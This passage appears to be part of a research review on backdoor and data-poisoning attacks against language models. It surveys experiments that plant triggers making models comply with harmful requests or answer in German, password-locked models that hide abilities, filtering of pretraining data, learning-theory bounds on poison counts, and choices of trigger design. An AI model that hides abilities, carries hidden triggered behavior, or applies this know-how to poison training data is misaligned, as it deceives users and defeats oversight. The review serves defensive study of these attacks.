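A model with a hidden ability can look exactly like a model without it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to tell them apart. In their terms, a model exhibits a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs, and possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt makes it do so. A reasonable prompt doesn't itself provide the skill. For example, it can ask the model to act as a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary.

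Researchers deliberately hid abilities in models with about 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models to solve programming, math and other problems well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. A password-locked model is therefore a backdoored model in which the trigger produces good performance. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden skill by further fine-tuning, without using the password.

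Unlocking the models took very little data. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, probably because a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from and is easier to memorize. Demonstrations from one subject also restored performance in others, so the fine-tuning cannot have worked by teaching the answers. Because locking a model by fine-tuning may change it only superficially, Greenblatt and colleagues also trained tiny models from scratch in the locked state, on a toy task of applying simple functions in sequence. Unlocking these took two to four times as much data, which was still a small amount.

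These counts do not directly show how many poisoned documents a backdoor would need. The team trained on the same few demonstrations many times. They also wanted to restore the skill on all prompts, whereas a backdoor must stay inactive until the trigger appears, and a model needs examples to learn that condition.

### Harmful compliance and German answers

The fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues add the condition. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters that already refuses harmful requests. Their training sets had three parts:

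- harmless instructions with ordinary answers
- harmful questions without the trigger, followed by refusals
- poisoned examples, which paired a harmful question and the trigger with a compliant answer

Every set contained as many refusals as poisoned examples, so the trigger was the only reliable sign of when to comply. The team discarded questions that the original model had answered without refusing. They trained for one pass through each set, in batches of 32 examples, and ran every setting five times.

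The formula that the team fitted to these runs shows how little the amount of clean data mattered between 1,000 and 100,000 examples:

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here β is the number of poisoned examples and n is the size of the training set. By this formula, an ASR of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. A hundredfold increase in data therefore raises the count by roughly an eighth, so u is about 0.03. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit their data, so these numbers summarize the tested range but are a poor basis for extrapolation.

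The backdoor was also precise. One model, trained on 100 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000, complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests and refused all the untriggered ones. When requests contained a similar but incorrect trigger, it refused 93% of the time. Its score on an easy science test fell from 95% to 75%, but an unpoisoned copy given the same kind of fine-tuning fell to 50%, so the poison did not cause the drop.

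Order mattered more than the amount of clean data. Twenty poisoned examples had an effect at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, where 100 worked very well. Fewer were needed at the end when the harmless training before them was shorter. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation, but they suspect that the harmless training shifts the model's parameters to a point from which the backdoor is harder to learn. The model already had the ability to comply in every case, yet the number of poisoned examples needed depended on what it had trained on just before.

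The team repeated the harmful-compliance task on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The team also trained the same model to answer English questions in German when the trigger appeared. GPT-3.5 had both abilities in the sense that Greenblatt and colleagues defined. The model had written the German translations in the poisoned examples itself, and the harmful answers came from copies that the team had jailbroken (prompted in ways that get around refusals).

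For the German task, the team used sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, the ASR passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is less than 0.1% of the largest set. The amount of clean data also had little effect on harmful compliance, but GPT-3.5 needed more poisoned examples than Llama to reach a high ASR. OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains models, so the team could not tell whether the training method, the learning rate or the size of the model caused the difference.

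Running both tasks on one model removes some of the differences that usually make studies of different payloads hard to compare. The obstacles differ, since GPT-3.5 answers in English by convention but was specifically taught to refuse harmful requests during safety training. Yet the amount of clean data hardly mattered in either task. The comparison is less useful for estimating K, because Souly and colleagues give a numerical threshold only for German and used different clean data for the two tasks. The model could also already do both tasks, so neither shows how much poisoned data it takes to teach a new ability.

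### The effect of the learning rate

OpenAI's service lets customers scale the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Souly and colleagues varied this multiplier from 1 to 16 on the German task with 1,000 examples. The backdoor needed 90 poisoned examples to exceed an attack success rate (ASR) of 80% at the lowest setting, and 20 at the highest. Lower learning rates also required more poisoned examples in the Llama runs.

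This is a 4.5-fold change in the threshold count for the same model, trigger, payload and amount of clean data. The developer sets the learning rate, and the attacker normally does not know it. If one study finds a threshold of 50 for one behavior and another study finds 200 for a different one, the learning rate alone could account for the difference. Good evidence that one behavior is harder to implant than another requires a much larger gap or matched learning rates.

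### Compliance without any harmful text

In the Llama and GPT-3.5 compliance runs, the poisoned examples contained harmful answers, so the model might have learned some of the content from them. Tan, Huang and Li (2025) removed that possibility in *The 'Sure' Trap*. Their poisoned examples paired a harmful question and a one-word trigger with only the word "Sure" as the answer. The rest of the training set was ordinary instructions and an equal number of harmful questions with refusals.

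They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, 5 to 250 of them poisoned. They then tested each model on 100 new harmful questions that the original model had refused. An automated judge labeled each response safe or unsafe.

The share of triggered responses that began with "Sure", the one-word answer the models learned, rose to nearly 100% between 20 and 50 poisoned examples. Beyond about 50, the models also produced harmful text after "Sure" in 60% to 80% of cases. Without the trigger, the smaller model's rate stayed below 15%. The threshold was about the same for both model sizes, all training set sizes and every trigger word tested.

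The poison contained no harmful answers, so the harmful text must have come from what the models already knew. This is the most direct evidence that a few dozen examples can redirect a latent ability without teaching it.

After about 50 poisoned examples, GPT-3.5, by contrast, almost always answered "Sure" to triggered questions and then stopped, so its attack success rate was close to zero. Tan and colleagues attribute this to stronger safety training, which they think separates agreeing from carrying out the request. A simpler explanation is that every poisoned example ended right after "Sure", and GPT-3.5 may have learned the examples exactly, while the Llama models generalized beyond them.

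The team also tried poison made only from harmless questions. The model then had to carry the habit of agreeing over to harmful requests, which were no longer in its training set. The "Sure" response took about 150 poisoned examples to become reliable, three times as many as before. Even then, the smaller Llama model produced harmful answers to only about 20% of triggered questions, compared with 5% without the trigger. So even when the model already has the ability, an attacker needs more poisoned examples if they are less like the intended behavior.

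### Models that never learned the subject

Nearly all backdoor experiments use abilities the model already has, so there is little direct evidence about teaching a new one through a backdoor. The closest substitute is defensive research in which developers remove a subject from the pretraining corpus and then measure how much fine-tuning is needed to restore the model's knowledge of that subject.

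In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed documents related to potential biological threats, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They then tested the models on a benchmark that uses harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. On the questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone, an unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models scored about 34%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Filtering did not affect the models' general abilities.

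The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the missing subject, as an attacker with a copy of a model could. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with the best post-training safeguards. Earlier post-training safeguards, which suppress knowledge the model already has, generally failed after dozens or hundreds of examples.

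Three hundred million tokens is about 700 times the total length of the 250 documents in the gibberish experiments. The text was also entirely on the subject, with no clean data mixed in, which is a much easier setting than someone scattering pages across the web would face. However, the benchmark covers a broad field of science, and an attacker might need only a narrow part of one. O'Brien and colleagues also expect good training text to be a bigger obstacle than computation, noting that the dataset and benchmarks they borrowed had cost over $200,000 to make. A poisoner would have to supply the text but not the computation, since the developer pays for the training.

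Two further studies tested whether the amount of training needed to teach a missing ability changes with model size. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering worked better on larger models. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Undoing the filtering took ten times as much fine-tuning as undoing a leading method of removing knowledge after training. However, larger models needed fewer examples to recover the medical knowledge, relative to the size of their original training run.

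Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the opposite trend. Their models have 8 million to 3 billion parameters and predict the building blocks of proteins instead of words. They left viral proteins out of the training data and later fine-tuned the models on the missing sequences. This restored nearly all the lost performance, but larger models needed a larger share of the original training data.

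Part of the disagreement may come from how much data each study trained on. Rathi and Radford trained Chinchilla-optimal models, whose corpora grow with model size, so a constant number of examples would be a smaller share of a larger model's corpus. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens, so a rising share means a rising count. They also defined recovery as matching an unfiltered model of the same size, which gets harder as models grow because larger unfiltered models learn more about viral proteins. If the same holds for text, teaching a model everything an unfiltered model of its size would have learned takes more examples as models grow, but teaching it a fixed set of facts might not.

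### Knowledge and willingness

Filtering protects against some behaviors much better than others. Two other teams had removed toxic and other harmful text from pretraining data and found that the models were sometimes easier to manipulate, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues tested one of these, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, by fine-tuning it on 3,900 pairs of harmful requests and answers. It was only slightly more resistant to this fine-tuning than a model trained on unfiltered data.

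They suggest that the difference is between knowledge and propensity. Scientific facts are precise and come from a small part of the corpus, so a filter can remove them. A propensity, such as using abusive language or attempting to comply with any request, is a style of response that needs no precise information, so leaving examples of it out of the corpus does not make it hard to learn. They caution that the model was small and may not be representative.

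For a poisoner, willingness is therefore cheap almost everywhere. Knowledge is cheap only where pretraining has already supplied it.

### How well the distinction predicts the count

The table compares the fine-tuning results. The studies use different cut-offs for success, and the last row measures how much knowledge of a missing subject returns, without any trigger.

| Behavior | Model | Ability present beforehand? | Examples needed |
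|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests (Souly and colleagues) | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Yes | about 30–34, by the fitted formula |
| Answers in German (Souly and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 | Yes | 50–90, or 20 at a high learning rate |
| "Sure", usually followed by harmful text (Tan and colleagues) | Llama, 1 and 8 billion | Yes | about 50 |
| Hidden tool call (*SilentCall*) | Qwen, 4 billion | Probably | at least 750 |
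| Knowledge of a filtered field of biology (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | Mostly not | up to 80,000 passages, each seen twice |

As hypothesized, the largest gap is between unlocking an ability the model has and teaching a new one. Thresholds for latent capabilities range from tens to hundreds of poisoned documents, while teaching the missing field of knowledge took on the order of a hundred times more than even the hidden tool call. No plausible difference in learning rate would explain that.

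Among abilities the model already has, the distinction between unlocking and teaching is much less useful for predicting how many examples are needed. The hidden tool call took at least 15 times as many examples as the "Sure" response, although a model sold for use in agents presumably knows how to call tools. The learning rate, the strictness of the cut-off and the trigger may each explain part of the gap. The amount of information the examples have to convey may also contribute, since it sets a minimum number of examples.

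The line between having and lacking an ability is also less sharp than the hypothesis implies. Filtered models still scored above chance on the subject removed from their training data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. Most large models probably know at least a little about almost everything, so the number of documents needed to teach an ability may depend on how much of it is missing. A single new fact, such as the false geography that Zhang and colleagues planted, is also new knowledge, but it is far less to teach than a whole field.

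A model can also get knowledge after training. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, the models did well. An agent that can search the web could look up what its training left out, and the poison would then only need to make it search.

Conversely, having the knowledge may not be enough. GPT-3.5 could already answer the harmful questions and learned to reply "Sure" to them, but it didn't go on to answer them. It did so when the poisoned examples contained complete answers. How directly the examples must demonstrate a behavior to unlock an existing ability seems to vary from model to model.

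If the distinction is broadly right, the number of poisoned documents needed to implant a given complex behavior could fall sharply at the model size where the underlying skill appears, even if the number needed to trigger gibberish stays constant across model sizes.

### Changing only the skill

A direct test would implant the same backdoor in two models that differ only in whether they have the relevant skill. The medical models of Rathi and Radford are a safe starting point, since only one of the two versions learned medicine. Their work indicates that filtered models can still learn to refuse questions about the missing subject.

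Researchers could train both versions to decline medical questions, then fine-tune them on identical poisoned examples that pair a medical question and a trigger with a correct answer. The learning rate and clean data would also be the same, and the number of poisoned examples would range from ten to tens of thousands. The test questions would have to be absent from the training data, because a model without medical knowledge could otherwise succeed by memorizing answers.

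Each response needs two scores: whether the model attempts an answer, and whether the answer is correct. If the hypothesis is right, both versions will start attempting answers after a similar number of examples, probably tens. The version that learned medicine should start giving correct answers at about the same point, while the filtered version should need far more examples. A second backdoor with a payload that both versions can produce, such as text in capital letters, would be a control. If its threshold differed between the two versions, the filtered version would be harder or easier to poison in general.

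A third version, using a model trained with whole medical documents filtered out, would show whether the divide between latent and new capabilities is sharp. Filtering whole documents removes less medical knowledge than filtering individual tokens. It set the largest model back by a factor of about 30 in computation, compared with 7,000 for token filtering. If this version needed more poisoned documents to produce correct answers than one of the other two versions and fewer than the other, the number required would depend on how much of the skill is missing, and the labels "latent" and "new" would be only a rough guide.

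## How much a behavior must convey and how many examples that takes

Some behaviors may need more poisoned examples than others because they take more information to specify, even when the model already has the abilities involved. A model that learns to answer in German after a trigger picks one language from the few dozen it knows. Learning to recommend a specific book for each of 1,000 questions takes much more information, because the number of possible lists of books is enormous.

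The information content of a behavior is the number of bits needed to single it out from the alternatives the learner considers plausible. Choosing among N equally plausible alternatives takes log₂ N bits, so choosing one language out of 32 takes 5 bits. Choosing one book out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and choosing one of those books separately for each of 1,000 questions takes about 10,000 bits. When the alternatives are not equally plausible, a behavior to which the learner assigns probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. The information content therefore depends on the learner's expectations as well as on the behavior.

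### The bound for a finite set of hypotheses

A standard result in learning theory converts bits into examples. Suppose a learner has a finite set H of hypotheses, one of which is correct, and settles on any hypothesis that fits every example it has seen. It needs at most m examples, where

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

to be sure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that its choice is wrong on no more than a share ε of new cases of the same kind.

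The proof starts with a hypothesis that is wrong on more than a share ε of cases. It fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε and m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such hypotheses, so the chance that any of them fits all m examples is below |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner gets at least 90% of cases right with 95% confidence. That is close to the test in *SilentCall*, which counts a backdoor as installed when its attack success rate (ASR) reaches 90%.

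| Alternatives | Bits | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | about 37 |
| 1,000 | about 10 | about 99 |
| 2^32 (about 4 billion) | 32 | about 252 |
| 2^100 | 100 | about 723 |

Each extra bit a behavior must convey requires about 7 more examples, on top of a fixed 30 needed for 95% confidence. Halving ε doubles every number in the last column.

Corpus size does not appear in the formula. The m examples are all inputs with the trigger, the same kind the learner will face later. Ordinary text never contains the trigger, so no amount of it rules out any hypothesis about what should follow the trigger. This corresponds to u = 0 in n* = K × D^u × N^(−v), with K rising with the information content of the behavior, and it matches the fixed count for gibberish.

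The bound gives a number of examples that is always enough, but a given behavior may need far fewer. It assumes the worst case, in which each example has only a one-in-ten chance of exposing a bad hypothesis. A poisoned document that spells out a fixed payload rules out almost every other fixed payload at once, so learning a command of several hundred bits need not take thousands of examples. The behaviors that need many examples are those whose correct output varies with the input. If each example shows the right book for only one question, even an ideal learner needs about 900 examples to get 900 of the 1,000 recommendations right.

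### Theory written for backdoors

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) applied this kind of reasoning to backdoors in classifiers. In its running example, an attacker adds an unnoticeable mark to spam messages, labels them "not spam" and slips them into a spam filter's training data. The filter should then let through any marked message while treating the rest normally.

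They proved that the attack works if ordinary data leave some of the model's features unused and the mark shows up in one of those. The number of poisoned examples needed is then at most of the order of

(VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a set of hypotheses can label in every possible way, replaces ln|H| when the set is infinite. The bound again does not depend on the number of clean examples, so with enough clean data the poison can be an arbitrarily small share of the training set. Manoj and Blum therefore derived a fixed poison count for simple classifiers four years before Souly and colleagues measured one in language models.

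Manoj and Blum also identify when a backdoor is possible. They define memorization capacity as the number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs that a model can label arbitrarily without changing its answers on ordinary data. If that number is zero, no backdoor can be planted. Capacity is high when a model has many more dimensions than its data use. For linear classifiers in that situation, they show that even a randomly chosen trigger will usually work, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the clean data look like.

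The formula is of little use for predicting how many poisoned documents a language model needs, because the VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of parameters. Taken literally, the formula would guarantee success only with far more than 250 documents, and with more for larger models. The gibberish experiments found that the number needed did not grow with model size. Kaneko also notes that bounds of this type are loose at the scale of current language models.

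Kaneko argues that installing a backdoor means learning its trigger rule, which implies that an attacker can't install a rule that no practical algorithm can learn. The general lower bound on the number of examples again grows with the VC dimension, but it applies to the hardest rule a model can represent, and easy rules may need far fewer.

### Poisoning that lowers general quality

Attacks on a model's overall accuracy need more poisoned examples as the dataset grows. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) shows that a poisoned share slightly above ε/2 can be enough to push a learner that minimizes its training errors past an error rate of ε. To cause 10% error, an attacker might corrupt just over 5% of the data, so that wrong labels outnumber right ones on inputs that make up 10% of the data. A backdoor doesn't need to outnumber correct labels, because the clean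 data contain none for triggered inputs.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied the same kind of damage in language models. They pretrained pairs of models that differed only in whether a share r of the training tokens was poisoned, then compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

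Δ ≈ C × r^a

The exponent a was not a whole number, which is unexpected if the training objective changes smoothly with r. In that case, the best parameters shift by an amount proportional to r. Loss is flat at its minimum, so this small shift raises the loss by an amount proportional to r². Halder and colleagues proved that smooth dependence generally forces a = 2, and that a fractional exponent needs some sharper mechanism.

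In their mechanism, the data are heavy-tailed, so rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful signal. If training caps each example's influence, a higher cap keeps more of the rare clean signal but also gives each poisoned example more influence. Choosing the cap to balance these effects gives a fractional exponent, which the team worked out exactly for a simplified form of linear regression.

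How quickly the damage shrinks as the poison rate falls depends on how much clean data there is for each parameter. Let q describe the tail, so that the chance of a value above t falls as t^(−q). The damage scales as the poison rate raised to an exponent, which is q/(q + 2) when the number of samples per parameter stays fixed and 2 − 2/q when clean data become plentiful before the poison rate becomes small. For q = 2 these exponents are 0.5 and 1, so cutting the poison rate a hundredfold reduces the damage tenfold with scarce data and a hundredfold with ample data.

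These exponents cannot be used to calculate how many poisoned documents a backdoor needs. Halder and colleagues did not measure attack success, used higher poison rates than backdoor studies do, and caution that their law may not extend to very small rates. The regression results are exact, but their link to real pretraining depends on unproven assumptions about training dynamics.

The reason for the two exponents suggests an analogy to backdoors. In the model with scarce data, each parameter learns from only a few clean examples, so a single poisoned one can dominate it. With ample data, each parameter learns from many clean examples, which dilute the poison. A trigger string that never occurs in clean text resembles the first case however large the corpus is, because no clean examples compete with the poison. A payload that must override a pattern common in ordinary text is more like the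 second case, so the poison rate could matter there.

### Gradient training and the ideal learner

The finite-hypothesis bound assumes a learner that can check every hypothesis against the data. Language models learn by small adjustments to their parameters, which can be far less efficient. Kaneko's paper includes an experiment in which the number of possible rules is known exactly, so it shows how large the gap can be.

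The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the easy version, the backdoor fired if the number at one secret position was 512 or more. Picking out one of the 16 possible rules takes 4 bits, for which the bound gives 58 examples. Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters were still close to chance after fine-tuning on 100 triggered examples, with average accuracies of 53% to 62% on new inputs. They reached 68% to 83% with 1,000 examples and 86% to 94% with 10,000, more than a hundred times the bound. Part of the gap arises because the models were not told that only 16 rules were possible, so they had to choose among many more.

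In the hard version, the rule was the secret arithmetic over the whole list, which the models failed to learn even with 10,000 examples. Its key has 16 numbers with 1,024 possible values each, or 160 bits, for which the bound gives about 1,140 examples. The data contained enough information to identify the rule, but gradient training did not find it. The number of bits therefore doesn't measure how hard a rule is to find.

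The hidden tool call in *SilentCall* shows that a behavior can need many examples even when it has little to convey. Its payload was one fixed command, written out in every poisoned example, and its trigger was a system date in a chosen year. It still took at least 750 examples, the number the bound would assign to a behavior of about 104 bits. The number must depend partly on how fine-tuning changes the model's habits, for instance on how strong the response being replaced is.

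### Interference from clean data and forgetting

Clean data can help an attacker, because the model must also learn when the backdoor should stay inactive. In the *SilentCall* runs where poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors fired on at most 2% of untriggered prompts. In the runs where poisoned examples did outnumber clean ones, only 7 of 27 successful backdoors met that threshold. A pretraining corpus contains a practically unlimited number of untriggered examples.

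*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with clean data can strengthen the planted behavior. In experiments where that behavior was answering in German, the effect appeared when the clean data were number sequences, weakened when ordinary instructions and answers were mixed in, and disappeared when the clean data were only ordinary instructions and answers. A formula with a single term for the amount of clean text can't account for these differences between kinds of clean data.

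Memorization research offers evidence of dilution. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the pretraining data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each text appeared between 0 and 256 times, in a corpus of either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. At the same number of repetitions, models trained on the larger corpus memorized the texts less well. The researchers recommend enlarging the corpus to protect sensitive data, which implies that u is above 0 for memorized text.

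This conflicts with the backdoor results only if the two tasks are alike. A gibberish backdoor doesn't require the model to store specific content, and its trigger is a string that clean text never uses. A passage from a novel consists of ordinary words, and the model keeps learning other continuations for them. If this is the reason for the difference, a payload that depends on remembering particular facts or long strings may be more vulnerable to dilution than gibberish is. Differences in corpus size also complicate the comparison. The 500-billion-token corpus was about 22 times the Chinchilla-optimal size for the smaller model, whereas Souly and colleagues used at most twice the optimal size.

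Wei and colleagues also trained models that saw the inserted texts only during part of pretraining, and found that the models could forget the texts once they stopped seeing them. Forgetting could mean that an attack needs a fixed rate of poisoned documents rather than a fixed number. If clean text gradually erases what a model learned from one poisoned document, the backdoor builds up only if the next one arrives before the effect has faded. The gibberish backdoor still worked with average gaps of about 1 billion tokens in the largest model's corpus, but 250 documents in a corpus of 33 trillion tokens would be 132 billion tokens apart on average.

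### What a pretrained model already expects

The bound treats every hypothesis as equally likely, but a pretrained model starts out strongly favoring some over others. A version of the bound accounts for this by replacing ln|H| with ln(1/p), where p is the probability the learner assigns to the correct behavior before seeing any examples. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 as before, a behavior with a prior probability of 1 in 8 needs about 51 examples, however many other behaviors the model could produce, while one with a prior probability of 1 in 2^100 needs 723. A behavior that takes pages to describe can therefore take few examples to teach if the model already represents it compactly.

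In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued training Pythia models on data that included new passages and copies of those passages with the tokens shuffled. Shuffled text is much less predictable, so each token carries more information. After one exposure, the model with 6.9 billion parameters could reproduce about 12 tokens in a row from a normal passage and about 5 from a shuffled one. With repeated exposure, later checkpoints memorized longer stretches than earlier ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that better models store new text more easily because they need fewer bytes to encode it.

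This would also give larger models an advantage. Studies summarized in *FictionalQA* (2025) consistently find that larger models memorize more and can do so after fewer repetitions. Therefore, v may be above 0 for payloads of specific text.

Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, tested the role of prior expectations in fine-tuning. They added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones to make a model include a chosen subject in its answers whenever it got a certain task, such as writing a poem from a title, with no separate trigger. The subject was a fixed term in one version, such as a particular year, and any member of a category in the other, such as any year from a list of 56.

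Years in general were easier to plant than one fixed year. When each example mentioned the subject five times, the average ASR over 12 models was 78% for the category and 65% for the fixed year. The poisoned examples contained only 7 different years, but the models used 39 on average, so they had learned the category and not just those 7 years. With names of people, a fixed name was easier to plant, at 50% against 13% for the category. The models mostly repeated the two or three names they had seen.

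The scoring favors the category version, since any listed year counts as a success. That cannot explain the failure with names, because the list of names was longer, at 86 entries. More plausibly, the model already has the simple concept of a range of years, so ten examples are enough to point to it, but they are too few to define an arbitrary selection of people.

### Payload length with the trigger held fixed

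The most direct test of the information account would hold the trigger fixed, vary only the length or unpredictability of the payload, and measure how many poisoned documents each payload requires. Nobody appears to have published these measurements for a standard language model, and the closest one comes from a different kind of model.

Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that start from blanked-out text and fill it in over many steps, instead of writing from left to right. They trained a 139-million-parameter model from scratch at a poison rate of 1%. The payload was a fixed text of 1, 5, 26 or 36 tokens, and they repeated the experiment with two trigger words. Besides ordinary data poisoning, they tried an attack in which the attacker also changes the training procedure. The table gives the ASR for each case.

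| Payload length | Data poisoning, first trigger | Data poisoning, second trigger | Altered training, first / second trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 1.6% | 0% | 100% / 87.5% |
| 5 tokens | 98.4% | 87.5% | 100% / 90.6% |
| 26 tokens | 89.1% | 85.9% | 95.3% / 100% |
| 36 tokens | 53.1% | 24.2% | 100% / 100% |

For payloads of 5 tokens or more, the attack success rate under data poisoning falls as the payload gets longer, as the information account predicts. The attack's failure at 1 token does not fit that account. It probably fails because a single token is such a small part of each training text that it has little effect on the model's updates.

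The decline with length is also ambiguous, because an output counts as a success only if it matches the target, and a long target offers more chances for a mistake. A model that got each token right 98% of the time would reproduce all 36 in only about half of its attempts. The altered training procedure reached at least 87.5% at every length from the same share of poisoned data, so the long payloads were learnable, and the way the model trained on the examples limited ordinary poisoning. Cao and colleagues kept the dose constant across lengths, so their results show that a longer payload is less reliable at a given dose but not how many more examples would make up for it.

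Sun and colleagues varied the length of the whole answer while keeping the planted content the same. With one mention of a fixed term per example, the average ASR was 33.7% for answers of 100 words, 26.0% for 500 words and 11.4% for 1,000 words. Since the behavior conveyed the same information in each case, the drop must have another cause. The team attributes it to the term making up a smaller part of a longer answer and so having less influence on training. In a follow-up with 1,000-word answers, confining the term to the first fifth of each poisoned answer raised the ASR from 13.2% to 45.6% for years and from 15.4% to 55.6% for places.

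Changing the position of the content in the same ten examples made a more than threefold difference. Besides adding documents, an attacker can strengthen the signal by repeating the content within a document or changing its placement. A researcher comparing a short payload with a long one has to keep repetition and placement constant too, or the comparison will mix the examples needed to convey more information with those needed to make up for a weak signal.

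## Exact strings and meanings as triggers

The experiments with 250 documents used a trigger that is about as easy to learn as possible, a single fixed string that almost never appears in ordinary text. An attacker may instead want a trigger that users set off without knowing it. Souly and colleagues note that the trigger could be a feature of how a prompt is written, which would let an attacker target, for example, a socio-economic group whose members write similarly.

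### Why a rare string is easy to learn

A rare string has no clean examples to compete with. It also becomes the same tokens every time, which gives the model one small, constant feature to detect. The model doesn't even have to learn the intended rule, because if every poisoned example opens with the same odd phrase, responding to the first word alone fits the data as well as requiring the whole phrase.

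In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) found that two small models learned different trigger rules from the same data. Lelle first fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to sort prompts into attacks and harmless requests, using 546 clean examples. The poisoned examples were attacks that began with a citation of an internet standard and carried the label "harmless". The ASR averaged 31% with 15 poisoned examples, 73% with 20 and 94% with 24, and a run with 25 reached 100%. The model had learned to react to the abbreviation for that family of standards, so any citation from the family set off the backdoor, while citations of other bodies' standards in the same format mostly did not. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters reacted instead to the common word at the start of the citation, and even a nonsense phrase that began with the same token set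 off its backdoor.

Lelle then tried a trigger phrase about twice as long and made mostly of common words. With 25 poisoned examples, the average ASR over three seeds was 79%, ranging from 67% to 90%. The citation had reached 79% with 21 examples, so the more ordinary phrase needed perhaps four more. That difference is far smaller than the 4.5-fold change that the learning rate alone caused in the German-answer experiments on GPT-3.5. The two phrases differ in length, word frequency and subject, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

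### Triggers made of several strings

Kaneko varied the complexity of a trigger by designing the backdoor to fire only if all of k fixed strings appeared in the input, with k from 1 to 10. The training samples had 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 examples, and Kaneko ran each setting with five seeds. The samples included near misses, which contained only some of the strings and were paired with ordinary answers. Kaneko recorded the smallest sample at which the model's error on new inputs fell to 5%, counting missed triggers and false alarms equally.

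The sample size an attacker needed grew with k, the number of strings the trigger requires. The sample sizes tested were roughly threefold apart, so the results can't show whether the growth is proportional to k or faster. Proportional growth would be unsurprising, because if each near miss lacks one string, only one in k of them shows that a particular string is required, and covering every string equally well takes k times as many near misses.

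Kaneko mainly studied a defender who tries to reconstruct the trigger rule. A defender with correctly labeled examples needed about as many as the attacker, never fewer, and at most one grid step more. A second defender had to find likely triggers with a search tool and label them by watching the backdoored model. For three to eight strings, this defender needed about one grid step more than the first. At nine strings, the second defender failed to reach 5% error within 10,000 examples on some seeds, and at ten strings it failed on most. The defender results also give a rough upper estimate for the attacker, who probably needed no more than about 3,000 examples for a trigger of eight strings.

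The strict criterion matters here because a model that fired on any one of the ten strings would have a perfect ASR but fail Kaneko's test completely. The growth with k therefore comes from requiring a precise trigger, and an attacker who doesn't mind false alarms might avoid it.

When a trigger combines different kinds of cues, the model may rely mostly on one of them. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used the length of the input as a trigger, and in one variant the input also had to begin with a special token. The model tended to rely on the token more than on the length. To make it respect both conditions, the researchers trained it on all four combinations of token and length and added normal examples just short of the required length. *BadSkill* (2026), a study of backdoored models bundled with add-ons for AI agents, found that triggers combining four or more fields became overly specific, which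 may keep them from generalizing.

### Topics, styles and formats at the same dose

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared four triggers on multiple-choice questions: a change in the formatting of the answer labels, rare tokens, invisible characters, and questions about AI. The payload was to choose the first option. All four triggers worked, and the topic trigger had a higher ASR (99.2%) than the invisible characters (86.4%). If meaning were simply harder to learn than an exact string, a topic trigger should do worse at the same dose.

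The team fixed the poison rate at 5% of 20,000 training examples, which makes 1,000 poisoned examples, or 250 different ones repeated four times each. That is a lot for such a simple payload, and the team ran each setting only once. The comparison shows that a topic can be as good a trigger as a string when there is plenty of poison, but it doesn't show how few poisoned examples either one needs.

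The runs in which Wu and colleagues lowered the dose are more informative. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on poisoned examples that were either all different or made by repeating or paraphrasing a smaller set. In the sentiment task, the payload was to label any text about AI as negative.

| Trigger | Poisoned examples | Different source texts | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI topic (sentiment task) | 100 | 100 | at least 99% |
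| AI topic (sentiment task) | 200 | 50, repeated or paraphrased | below 8% |
| Label format (multiple choice) | 200 | 50, repeated word for word | 56% |
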